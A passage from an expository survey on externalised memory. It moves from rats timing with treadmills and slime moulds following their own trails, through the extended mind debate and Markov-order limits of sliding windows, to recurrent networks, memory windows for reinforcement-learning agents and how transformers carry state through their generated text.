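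Safaie and colleagues then trained other rats under conditions in which the routine no longer gave the right answer, and in one case restored it:

| Condition | Rats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belt speed random, 5 to 30 cm/s | 10 | Approached too early; precise mainly near 11.5 cm/s |
| Penalty for starting at the front | 8 | Never became as accurate as the main group |
| Wait of 3.5 s, belt at 10 cm/s | 7 | More variable for the length of the wait |
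| Wait of 3.5 s, belt at 20 cm/s | 6 | Less variable than at 10 cm/s |
| Belt never moves | 10 | Poor and highly variable |

The two rows with a 3.5-second wait are the strongest evidence against an internal timer. A shorter wait should be easier to time internally, but the rats were worse at it until the belt went twice as fast, so that the ride to the wall again took about the right time. Six rats that had spent weeks learning to wait 7 seconds on a still belt also learned the normal task no faster than beginners. If they had learned the duration itself, it should have helped them.

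Safaie and colleagues conclude that brain activity alone may not be enough for timing over several seconds. It is safer to conclude only that rats rely on the belt and wall when they can use them. Neuroscience News describes a study by Zidan Yang, Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues that found a timer in the brain. Silencing the motor cortex paused the timer, and silencing the striatum reset it. An animal can have such a timer and still use the wall when there is one.

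### The body as a store

The gaze and the treadmill both store time as a position, but a position can store other things too. Suppose a light at the start of a corridor shows whether to turn left or right at the far end, and then goes out. A robot without internal state can move to the left wall if the light means left and to the right wall if it means right. Its position across the corridor then stores the one bit it needs, so it can stay beside the nearer wall until the end and turn towards that wall.

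In *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005) gave a simulated agent with a reactive controller two tasks that seem to require internal state. The agent had to orient itself by sight, although its sensory input could be inverted, and to discriminate between objects. They explained its success by analysing both how the controller responds at each instant and how the agent and its environment change together over time. The agent's current sensory input depends on where its recent movements have taken it.

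In the loop equations, x includes everything outside the policy, so the body counts as part of the surroundings. Deverett and colleagues likewise describe their agent as using the external environment as a clock, although gaze direction is arguably a property of the eye. The distinction between body and surroundings matters mainly when someone wants to erase the memory, because clearing the room removes a trail on the floor but doesn't move the robot away from the wall.

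### Trails

The word *stigmergy*, which Peshkin and colleagues borrowed for their memory bits, comes from Pierre-Paul Grassé's 1959 work on termites. The standard example is the pheromone trail that guides ants to food. Usually one ant lays the trail and others follow it, but an animal can also respond to its own traces, which Deverett and colleagues call autostigmergy. The Conversation mentions honeybees that chemically mark flowers they have emptied, and wolves, foxes and chipmunks that urinate where they have dug up stored food.

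These animals have brains, so they could also remember the places internally. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no brain. It spreads over a surface as a network of tubes and leaves a mat of transparent slime behind. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested whether it uses this slime to keep track of where it has been.

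In the first experiment, slime moulds chose between the arms of a Y-shaped maze with the same food at both ends. When only one arm had slime on it, 39 of 40 moulds took the clean one. When both arms had slime, the moulds showed no preference and still went for the food, so they avoid slime only when they have an alternative.

The main experiment used a standard problem from robotics. A U-shaped barrier stood between the mould and a well of sugar solution, with the open side facing the mould. The sugar spread through the agar jelly under the barrier and drew the mould into the trap. To get out, the mould had to move away from the sugar. Half of the 48 dishes had clean agar. In the other half, Reid and colleagues had covered the agar with slime so that a mould's own trail no longer stood out.

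On clean agar, 96% of the moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours, compared with 33% on slime. The moulds on slime also spent almost ten times as long going over ground they had already covered.

The coating seems to have hindered the moulds by hiding their trails, rather than by slowing them down or masking the taste of the sugar. The average speed was the same in both groups. When Reid and colleagues repeated the experiment without the barrier, with 13 clean dishes and 16 coated ones, they found no difference in time, distance or speed. The coating made a difference only where the mould had to avoid going back over its own tracks. A third of the moulds on coated agar still escaped, so a mould can get out without using its trail, though much less reliably.

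The experiment changes the trace without altering the organism, which neither Deverett and colleagues nor Kawai and colleagues did. The slime mould may also keep some memory inside its body. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes how tubes near a food source thicken while more distant ones shrink, so the network's shape records where the food was.

### Artifacts, and what a path can save

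Martin and colleagues sought a general definition of when surroundings work as memory. Their central term is the *artifact*. An observation o is an artifact of a different observation o′ if an agent that observes o must have observed o′ earlier. In their example, a reader called Alice can see a folded page, an unfolded page or something unrelated. She never sees the folded page without first seeing an unfolded one, so the folded page is an artifact of the unfolded page.

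This definition covers much more than bookmarks. If the only way into a kitchen is through the hall, the sight of the kitchen is an artifact of the hall, even though nobody has left a mark.

The main theoretical result is the Artifact Reduction Theorem. Let H be a history that contains an artifact. The theorem says that there is a shorter history H′, with one observation fewer, that carries just as much information about the next observation:

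I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′)

The proof removes the earlier observation o′ from H, leaving H′. The information in H is the information in H′ plus whatever o′ adds once H′ is known. H′ still contains the artifact o, which implies o′, so o′ adds nothing.

This argument has a gap. By the definition, o guarantees only that o′ occurred at *some* earlier time. The proof requires o′ to have occurred at the particular step from which it removes an observation, but an agent that knows o′ occurred does not in general know when. The lemma used in the proof assumes a fixed time.

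Suppose Alice sees a folded page at step 3, and the two observations before it are equally likely to be

- unfolded, unrelated
- unrelated, unfolded
- unfolded, unfolded.

Suppose also that her actions reveal nothing more and that a different observation follows in each case. The full history then carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information about the next observation. Removing either the first observation or the second leaves only 0.92 bits. Removing the folded page would lose nothing, because it appears in all three cases, but that isn't the step the proof takes.

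The proof does work for an artifact that shows both what happened and when, such as a dated note. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Martin and colleagues give a revised definition with an extra condition on the steps in between, but it still requires only that the event happened at some earlier time. Even where the theorem holds, it is about the number of observations in a history and not the number of weights an agent needs, which is what the experiments measure.

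For their experiments, Martin and colleagues say that an agent externalises memory if it does better with artifacts than any agent of the same design, with no more learnable weights, does without them. In practice, they tested the slightly different condition that an agent with artifacts did at least as well as a *larger* agent without them.

The agents had to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell had its own faint pattern of 8 by 8 black and white pixels, and the full view was the 3 by 3 block of cells around the agent. An agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and then went back to the start, so its total reward is the number of times it got there. The simpler agents estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels. The table gives their average total reward over 30 runs, by the number of weights per action:

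| What the grid shows | 16 | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path 8 steps too long | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
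| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path, the smallest agent, which had 16 weights, did over three times as well as an agent with 64 weights and no path. Small neural networks trained with the DQN algorithm also gained, but less. One with three layers of 16 units improved from 3,658 to 4,313.

It is less clear that memory explains these gains. In every row except the last, the experimenters drew the picture and it never changed, so it held no information about what the agent had done in that run. With the full view, the agent didn't need such information, because each cell had a pattern that identified it. A good path or a landmark only makes the right action easier to compute from the pixels.

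Agents with more weights also have a wider view, so the columns differ in both. An agent with 576 weights sees all 24 by 24 pixels, while one with 16 weights sees only the 4 by 4 pixels in the middle.

The last row is the real test of memory because the agent's own movements drew the trail. At every step the program picked 300 of the grid's 10,816 pixels at random and cleared them with a probability of 25%. A mark therefore lasted about 144 steps on average, long enough to record several trips. Agents of every size did better with the trail than without it, but only the agent with 256 weights met the test condition at the 5% level.

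That one success depends on an oddity in the first row, where the agent with 400 weights did worse than the one with 256 when neither had a trail. With a trail, the agent with 256 weights scored 7,599, which beats the 6,434 scored by the agent with 400 weights and no trail. Under the original definition, the comparison should include agents of the same size. For these, the trail's advantage is 757, about 1.4 times its standard error, which is below the roughly 1.64 needed in a one-sided test at the 5% level. In their slides, Martin and colleagues describe the definition as only "approximately satisfied in a few cases" with this kind of trail.

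Martin and colleagues also state that there was no empirical evidence that reinforcement learning agents can externalise memory. Deverett and colleagues had published such evidence seven years earlier, and in some ways it is stronger. Their feedforward agent made its own record of something that differed from trial to trial, and it couldn't have done the task without that record. Martin and colleagues add a controlled comparison, with the trail visible in one condition and absent in the other.

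### Memory or only a cue?

Some philosophers would call the slime mould's trail part of its memory. Others would call it a cue to which an organism without that memory responds. The argument goes back to Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, which is about a man called Otto. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Inga, who has no such illness, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue as follows:

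1. Whether something is part of a person's memory depends on what it does, not on whether it is inside the head.
2. Otto's notebook does for him what Inga's biological memory does for her. It is always at hand, and he trusts what it says without checking.
3. So the notebook is part of Otto's memory.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a notebook can affect Otto's thinking, and he can depend on it completely, without the notebook being part of his thinking. To show otherwise, one would need a "mark of the cognitive", a property that separates cognitive processes from everything else. They propose that cognition involves content whose meaning doesn't come from convention, and that it works in particular ways that psychologists can study. The writing in a notebook meets neither condition. A short blog post, *Slime Mould, Extended Mind and Stigmergy* (2012), identifies this mark as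 the point in dispute and describes the mould's memory as extended "in the stigmergic sense".

Kourken Michaelian attacked the second premise in 2012. Biological memory isn't always available, because people forget, and they often check what comes to mind before relying on it. So the conditions that Otto's notebook meets don't describe Inga's memory well. Michaelian concluded that external records do a different job from biological memory.

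In *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind*, Sims and Kiverstein (2021) reply by giving up the comparison with brains. They argue that an organism can have extended cognition without a nervous system or any process that plays the same role as a brain. Martin and colleagues summarise the criteria that Sims and Kiverstein adopt from Michaelian's discussion, which are that a memory should be worth having for the organism, that it should be open to change, and that some process should select what is relevant.

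The slime trail meets these criteria fairly well. It raised the success rate in the trap from 33% to 96%, it grows as the mould explores, and the mould ignores it when both arms of a maze are coated. Martin and colleagues claim that their paths qualify too, although the fixed ones can't change, and suggest that the criteria may need refining, but one could equally conclude that a fixed path isn't a memory.

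Much of this dispute is about what "the system" means, since everyone in it can accept that the mould gets lost on a coated dish. The mould alone needs no memory to respond, because its present input reveals where it has been, whereas the mould and dish together have a memory in the slime. The dispute over Adams and Aizawa's mark is also partly verbal. Nobody expects a notebook to forget the middle of a shopping list more often than the ends, as people do, so the disagreement is over whether something has to behave like that to count as a memory.

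Other disagreements, such as whether a trace depends on the agent's own past, do change a prediction. If the trace does depend on it, a different past should lead to a different observation now and a different action. This is true of the gaze path, the slime and the fading trail, but not of a landmark, which looks the same to an agent however it got there.

Another is how much the agent depends on the trace. *Extended mind and artifactual autobiographical memory* (2022) treats this as a matter of degree for people and their mementoes, and counts a memory as extended when the dependence is strong. An experimenter can measure it by removing the trace. A mould with no internal record should explore a clean dish as if for the first time, while one that also stores its route internally should still avoid some places it has been.

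People also disagree about whose memory a trace is. Unlike an internal record, which guides only its owner, a trail should be able to guide any agent that can sense it. For their Y-maze test, Reid and colleagues had a separate culture from the same laboratory stock crawl over the agar beforehand and leave the slime, so the moulds that later avoided the coated arm had never been on it.

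## When a window of recent history is enough

Peshkin and colleagues' cart needed a memory bit because its location didn't show which way it had been going. If the cart could also see its last move, it wouldn't need the bit, because between the two ends it only has to keep going the same way. A *sliding window* is an input that contains the last N items of a sequence, with each new item pushing out the oldest. The Kk memories in Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments were windows of k observations. A language model's context window also becomes a sliding window when it is full, if the program around the model drops the oldest tokens.

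How long the window has to be depends on the sequence. Its *Markov order* is the smallest number of past items that make all older ones irrelevant to the next. James, Mahoney and colleagues (2010), in *The Many Roads to Synchrony*, write this as

R = min { ℓ : P(next item | last ℓ items) = P(next item | whole past) }

Coin tosses have order 0. A sequence that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 has order 1.

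### What a fixed window implies for a language model

A *Markov chain* is a process whose next state depends only on its current state. A language model that sees exactly the last N tokens is a Markov chain whose states are strings of N tokens. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves this by showing that the current string alone fixes the probabilities for the next token, and that appending that token and dropping the oldest one gives the next string.

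In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) also count shorter strings as states, since these occur while the window fills. With two possible tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They trained a small model with this vocabulary and window and wrote out its full table of transition probabilities. For GPT-3, they estimate about 10 to the power 9,632 possible transitions.

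Two texts with the same last N tokens therefore have the same possible continuations, with the same probabilities. Zekri and colleagues also prove that the prompt's influence on the chain eventually fades, provided every token always has some chance of coming next. In their small model, this took about 300 steps at the usual setting for randomness. At a much lower setting, the prompt still influenced the output after a million steps.

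For a large model, the proof gives almost no practical information. The speed it guarantees depends on the probability of the least likely string of N tokens, which is at most 1 divided by the number of such strings. For GPT-3, the guarantee therefore becomes informative only after more than 10 to the power 9,600 tokens.

Information can also last much longer than a window of N tokens if each token passes it on to the next. A model that always repeats its last token has a window of one, but its millionth token still shows what its first token was. Markov order measures only how far back a predictor has to look. A Markov chain can still be complex. Any computer with a finite memory is a Markov chain on the contents of that memory, and so is a recurrent network that generates text on such a computer.

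### The even process

Some very simple sequences have no finite Markov order. The *even process* produces 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in blocks of even length. It has two hidden states. In state A, it either emits 0 and stays in A or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A.

To predict the process as well as possible, a system only needs one bit, which records whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. If the number is even, the process is in state A and the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is odd, the process is in state B and the next symbol must be 1. *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (2011) shows that all possible pasts fall into exactly these two classes. A recurrent system can keep the bit up to date by resetting it at each 0 and flipping it at each 1.

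A window that contains a 0 works just as well, because the system can count the 1s after it. But if it contains only 1s, the system can't tell whether the block of 1s started an even or an odd number of steps ago.

Consider a window of even length L. If the process is in A when the window starts, it has to choose 1 over 0 at every second step to fill the window with 1s, which makes L/2 coin tosses. If it starts in B, the first 1 is forced, but L/2 coin tosses still follow. Either way,

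P(window is all 1s) = 2^(−L/2)

For L = 20 this is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. In a million symbols, there are about 1,000 places where a window of 20 is no help.

A longer window is less often all 1s, but when it is, the next symbol is just as hard to predict. The process spends two thirds of its time in A, and an even number of 1s returns it to the state it started from, so an all-1s window of any even length leaves the odds at two to one for A. The best prediction is then that the next symbol is 1 with probability 2/3, when the true probability is either 1/2 or 1. This adds about 0.25 bits of uncertainty at each such place. With L = 20, the average over all places is only 0.00025 bits per symbol, compared with the 0.67 bits that remain even when the hidden bit is known.

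James and colleagues give a general test for infinite order. Applied here, it starts with the set of all states the process could be in, {A, B}. After a 0, only A is left. After a 1, A has become B and B has become A, so the set is still {A, B}. Since a run of 1s can go on forever, no window length is always enough. The test depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

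Infinite Markov order is normal even among small machines. Of all 1,132,613 machines of a certain type with six states and two symbols, 98% have it. But an observer still identifies the state exponentially fast on average, as in the even process, so the infinite order usually comes from sequences that hardly ever occur.

Short windows can also be enough to learn a process even when they aren't enough to predict it. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* describes a program that found both states of the even process from 10,000 symbols by comparing histories of length three, though the model it found still has to keep one bit of memory from step to step.

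### The short-memory theorem

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, prove that a short window is good enough on average for a very wide class of sequences. Let I be the mutual information between the past and the future of the sequence, and compare the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ items with the best one that sees the whole past. Then

average extra uncertainty per item ≤ I / ℓ

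so a window of I/ε items keeps the average loss to ε bits.

The proof works because a predictor with a short window can't keep making errors that the distant past would have helped it avoid. Each such error reveals something about the distant past, and there are only I bits of relevant information. Take a block of ℓ items. The chain rule for mutual information splits I into what the past before the block adds to the first item, then to the second given the first, and so on. For every item in the block, a window of ℓ items reaches back at least to the start of the block, so the predictor's loss at that item is no larger than the corresponding term. The ℓ losses therefore add up to at most I, and their average is at most I/ℓ.

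A *hidden Markov model* has hidden states that change with fixed probabilities and produce visible symbols. If it has n states, I is at most log₂ n, because the past can affect the future only through the current state. With 1,024 states and a tolerance of 0.1 bits, a window of 100 symbols is enough, even if the starting state affects the output indefinitely. For example, if a machine endlessly repeats one long random string, a short piece of the string is usually enough to identify its position in the cycle.

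In the even process, I is 0.92 bits, so for a window of 20 the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 0.046 bits. The actual loss is almost 200 times smaller, but the general bound can't be much better, because Sharan and colleagues prove that some hidden Markov models need a window of about (log n)/ε.

The theorem assumes that the predictor sees each item after predicting it. In the parity task, the system receives the bits but not the correct answers, so it can't learn from its mistakes. If the bits are coin tosses, a system whose window misses even one of them can do no better than guess.

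Learning the best rule for a window is a separate problem. A table of all windows of 100 binary symbols would have about 10³⁰ rows, and each added symbol would double that number. Sharan and colleagues show that, under assumptions similar to standard ones about which problems are computationally hard, no efficient method can avoid this kind of exponential growth for every hidden Markov model.

Stronger assumptions give shorter windows. Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, assume that every hidden state can produce every observation. They then bound the average error from a window of M items by α^M, where

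α = (1 − δ₁)(2 − δ₂)

Here δ₁ measures how much the next hidden state's probabilities overlap for different current states, and δ₂ does the same for the observations. Both lie between 0 and 1. If δ₁ is 0.8 and δ₂ is 0.5, α is 0.3, and four items bring the bound below 1%. If δ₁ is 0.55 and δ₂ is 0.1, α is 0.855, and it takes 30 items. If α is 1 or more, the bound is useless. The even process doesn't meet the assumption, since state B never produces a 0, but its error also falls exponentially, so the assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

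### Replacing a recurrent network

These results are about sequences. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, ask instead when a given recurrent network could be replaced by one that sees only the last k inputs. They call a network *stable* if there is a number λ below 1 such that, for any input, two different internal states always end up closer together by at least that factor:

distance between new states ≤ λ × distance between old states

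Now run two copies of the network on the same inputs, one with its real internal state and one that started from zero k steps ago. After k steps, the difference between them has shrunk by a factor of at least λᵏ. If c is the most that a single input can add to the state, the state is never larger than c/(1 − λ). To keep the difference below ε, it is enough that

k ≥ log( c / ((1 − λ)ε) ) / log(1/λ)

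With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 66 inputs for λ = 0.9 and 917 for λ = 0.99. Miller and Hardt also prove that if gradient descent's steps shrink fast enough, the full and truncated networks end up with nearly the same weights.

A stable network can't have long-term memory, because the same input brings any two of its states closer together. This means it can't do the parity task on long sequences, where each 1 has to swap the "odd" and "even" states, and a swap leaves them just as far apart. An LSTM cell whose forget gate is at 1 isn't stable, because it keeps its old value in full.

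To test how much stability reduces performance in practice, Miller and Hardt trained a simple recurrent network (RNN) and an LSTM on four tasks. They then retrained both, forcing the weights back into a stable range after every update.

| Task and measure | RNN | Stable RNN | LSTM | Stable LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chorales by Bach, error (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in flight queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
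| Predicting words, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The simple RNN lost almost nothing, but the LSTM became clearly worse at predicting text. Miller and Hardt argue that even this gap is misleading. They found that different states of the ordinary LSTMs converged on real text, over about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words. Cutting off older inputs also made little difference once the window was moderately long.

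This is good evidence that these LSTMs made little use of the distant past. It is weaker evidence about language, because an LSTM may fail to learn long-range connections that exist in the text. Miller and Hardt acknowledge that when stable and unstable models do equally well, either the task doesn't require long-term memory or the unstable model doesn't have it. Their tests also measured average error, which by the short-memory theorem should be low for a good short-window predictor anyway.

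They conjecture that feedforward networks can approximate any recurrent network trained in practice, but they don't conclude that recurrent networks are unnecessary. Their truncated copy has k times as many weights when built as an ordinary feedforward network. It keeps no memory between windows, but it still performs k steps in a row, one for each input in the window.

### Windows for agents that act

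For an agent, a window is most useful if it reveals the state of the world. Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, call a problem *m-step decodable* if the last m observations and the actions between them always determine the state. In their example, one image from a robot's camera may show where the robot is but not how fast it is moving, while a few recent images show both. Programs that play video games often get the last few frames as input for the same reason.

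In such a problem, an agent can treat the whole window as a single observation, which Efroni and colleagues call a megastate. The megastate determines the true state, and together with the next action and observation, it determines the next megastate. The problem is therefore fully observable, and some policy that uses only the window is as good as any policy that uses the full history.

The drawback is that the number of megastates grows quickly with m. With 20 observations and 4 actions, there are 1,600 megastates for m = 2 but about 819 million for m = 5. Efroni and colleagues show that with 4 actions, an agent learning by trial and error may need a number of attempts that grows at least as fast as 4ᵐ. Their main algorithm avoids any dependence on the number of possible observations, which matters for camera images, but the growth with m remains.

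Some tasks don't require decodability. The cart can move back and forth between two middle locations indefinitely, so no fixed window is guaranteed to show whether it is loaded. But a cart that always continues in the direction of its last move never goes back and forth like this. Its last action serves as a one-bit register, which the cart rewrites at every step.

Often the observations are only hints. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, assume that different beliefs about the state lead to different expectations about the next observation. If b and b′ are two belief states, and Ob and Ob′ are the probabilities they give to the observations, then

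‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖

for some γ above 0, where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute differences. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random one otherwise has γ = 1/2. Nothing is assumed about how the state changes.

Suppose an agent forgets everything before some point and treats all S states as equally likely there. If its belief is wrong, it expects the wrong observations, and the actual ones correct it. Golowich and colleagues prove that after t steps the expected difference from the correct belief is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ S. With ten states and γ = 1/2, this difference is below 0.01 after 108 steps. So a policy that uses a window of moderate length can be nearly optimal, and an algorithm can find one in time that grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The bound holds only on average, so an old observation can still matter in rare histories.

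Golowich and colleagues show that planning remains hard under the weaker condition that every *pair* of states produces different observations, because two mixtures of states can still look the same.

A more recent result distinguishes between planning being easy and a short window being enough. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, assume only that some rule can guess the state from one observation and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. For ρ = 0.2, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the last 31 guesses was right. An agent that knew which guess was right could ignore everything before it.

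However, the agent doesn't know which guess was right, and older observations may help it judge. Dobson and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps the recent history and a set of probabilities for when the last correct guess occurred, and updates both at every step. The correct belief can depend on the entire past. Dobson and colleagues construct a problem in which the agent forgets a wrong starting belief too slowly for Golowich and colleagues' approach to work efficiently. A window plus a small running summary solves this problem, but the summary is state that the agent must carry from step to step.

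### Copying, counting and early cues

Whether a system needs recurrence depends a lot on what it has to remember for the task. Copying is easier with a window. To repeat 1,000 random bits after a separator, a system needs a window of 1,001 items, and it can then look up each bit when it is due. A recurrent system has to fit all 1,000 bits into its internal state before it starts repeating them. Counting is easier with recurrence, because an internal state of 20 bits can count up to a million events, while a system that recounts from its window has to keep every event there.

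Experiments on counting don't always test this difference. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) compares recurrent networks with small transformers on counting tasks, but its transformers have access to all the tokens so far at each step, so the window always contains everything the task requires.

A window does worst when a prediction depends on an early cue, but average error hardly shows this. Suppose a sequence begins with a random bit, continues with a million coin tosses and ends by repeating the first bit. A model with a window of 1,000 items gets the last bit wrong half the time, but it loses only one bit of information over the whole sequence, or about a millionth of a bit per item. Sharan and colleagues suggest reading their theorem partly as a warning against using average error as a measure. They propose testing models at chosen points instead,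 for example by asking questions about a text.

Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in this more direct way. In their Endless T-Maze, the agent goes through many corridors in a row. Each corridor starts with a new cue that replaces the last one and shows which way to turn at the end. The agent gains 1 point for a correct turn and loses 1 point for a wrong one. In another task, coloured cubes jump around a grid, and the agent has to keep its map of them up to date.

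The recurrent agents were best at replacing old information, which Shchendrigin and colleagues credit to the LSTM's forget gate. The transformer agents often failed at anything harder than retaining a cue, even though their design also passed stored values forward from earlier segments. In the Endless T-Maze, a window as long as one corridor contains the only cue that matters. An agent that failed with a window that long had the information it needed but hadn't learned to ignore old cues.

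*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) describes a different failure, in which the window contains everything but the model can't process it in time. One test uses short programs with instructions that can skip ahead, depending on earlier results. To find where a program stops, a system has to work through it in order, because whether an instruction runs depends on what happened before it. Another test requires tracking a position in a maze when some of the moves are missing.

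Transformers and Mamba, a newer design that also processes a sequence in parallel, did well up to a certain length and then became much less accurate. A single-layer LSTM kept working on considerably longer sequences. It performs one more step for every input, which a transformer can't do because its number of layers is fixed. A chain of thought adds steps, but Keiblinger argues that a transformer still has to interpret a long stream of observations correctly before it can write anything useful about them.

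## Generated text as a model's memory

The text a transformer generates is its external memory. Programs that run transformers also keep a key-value cache between steps. This cache looks like an internal state, but whether it is one depends on what it contains.

### What survives from one token to the next

Most current language models are *decoder-only* transformers, in which each position in the text can draw on itself and on earlier positions, but never on later ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write out the computation in full. In outline:

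1. The network turns each token into a list of numbers that depends only on the token and its position.
2. In each layer, it multiplies this list by fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each position.
3. The layer compares the query at position i with the keys at positions 1 to i. The better a key matches, the more weight its value gets in an average, which the layer adds to the list at position i. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately.
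4. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines a probability for every possible next token.

For the next token, the network needs only the keys and values of the earlier positions, and these are what the key-value cache holds.

Every entry in this cache is a function of the tokens so far. The proof goes layer by layer. At the start, the list at position i depends only on token i and its position. Now suppose that the lists entering some layer depend only on the tokens up to their own positions. The keys and values in that layer then do too, and since the layer combines only positions 1 to i, so does the list that it passes on at position i. The same therefore holds in every layer, and

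P(next token | cache, newest token) = P(next token | x₁, …, xₙ).

Anyone with the weights and the text can delete the cache, run the network over the text again and get the same probabilities. On real hardware the last digits may differ, because computers round after each addition. Li and colleagues note that this rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. The differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher, but they don't remove any record of the past.

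The model receives the chosen token but no record of the random draw that selected it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the network's computation is deterministic and that chance enters only when a program selects a token from the probabilities. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the program picks A if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6. Draws of 0.1 and 0.5 both give A, and afterwards the model is the same in both runs. The program may keep the seed of its random number generator, but it doesn't pass the seed to the model.

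### How much one token can carry

A choice among V tokens carries at most log₂ V bits, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000. The actual amount is usually far lower because the text so far makes most tokens unlikely. If one token has a probability of 90% and ten others have 1% each, the choice adds only 0.8 bits on average. If the program always picks the most likely token, the choice adds no information, because the text so far already determines it.

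An LSTM passes on much more information at each step than a single token holds. An LSTM with 1,000 cells carries forward 1,000 cell values and 1,000 outputs, or 32,000 bits if each is a 16-bit number. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares a token of about 15 bits with a transformer's list of 2,560 numbers at one position, which takes up 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as much.

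These figures are capacities, and few networks use their full capacity. They also compare only single steps, while the text grows with every token. After about 1,900 tokens of 17 bits each, the text can hold as many bits as this LSTM's whole state.

### Networks that get only their outputs back

Researchers compared these two kinds of feedback long before transformers existed. In the network that Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described, the hidden values from one step return as input at the next. Elman built on a 1986 proposal by Michael Jordan, whose network gets its outputs back instead:

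Elman: hidden values = φ(input, previous hidden values)

Jordan: hidden values = φ(input, previous output)

Jordan's design also lets the units that receive the output feed back into themselves, so they can hold a fading trace of older outputs. Without these self-connections, the network can carry forward only what its output contains. As in the earlier Fibonacci example, a yes-or-no output may leave out information needed for the next step.

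However, output feedback loses nothing if the outputs are free to contain whatever the network needs later. Siegelmann, Horne and Giles (1997), in *Computational Capabilities of Recurrent NARX Neural Networks*, proved this for networks that control engineers often use. A NARX network computes

y(t) = Ψ( u(t − nᵤ), …, u(t), y(t − n_y), …, y(t − 1) )

where u is the input, y the output and Ψ a feedforward network. Its only feedback is a fixed number of its own past outputs, yet it can simulate any fully connected recurrent network of a certain type, and so any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

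The proof requires the hidden units to have a bounded response that is constant below some threshold, and the output unit to be linear. Simulating one step of a recurrent network with N units takes N + 1 steps. To match a Turing machine, the outputs also need unlimited precision, so that a single number can hold an arbitrarily long memory. A language model has to spread a large memory over many tokens because each token can hold only a limited amount of information.

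### Five cups

A model can have all the information it needs in its context window and still be unable to work out the answer in one pass. Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them:

| Swap positions | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 1 and 3 | E D C B A |

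Five cups can be arranged in 120 ways, so seven bits are enough to store the current arrangement. If the only question is where cup A ends up, there are five possible answers, which take less than three bits to store. A recurrent network can update the stored arrangement after each swap.

A transformer that has to answer immediately after reading the list of swaps has no stored arrangement to update. In the parity task it can count the 1s in any order, but here the order matters. Making the first two swaps in reverse order gives E B A D C instead of C B E D A. One way to use parallel computation is to merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge pairs of those, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows, though slowly, while the number of layers is fixed.

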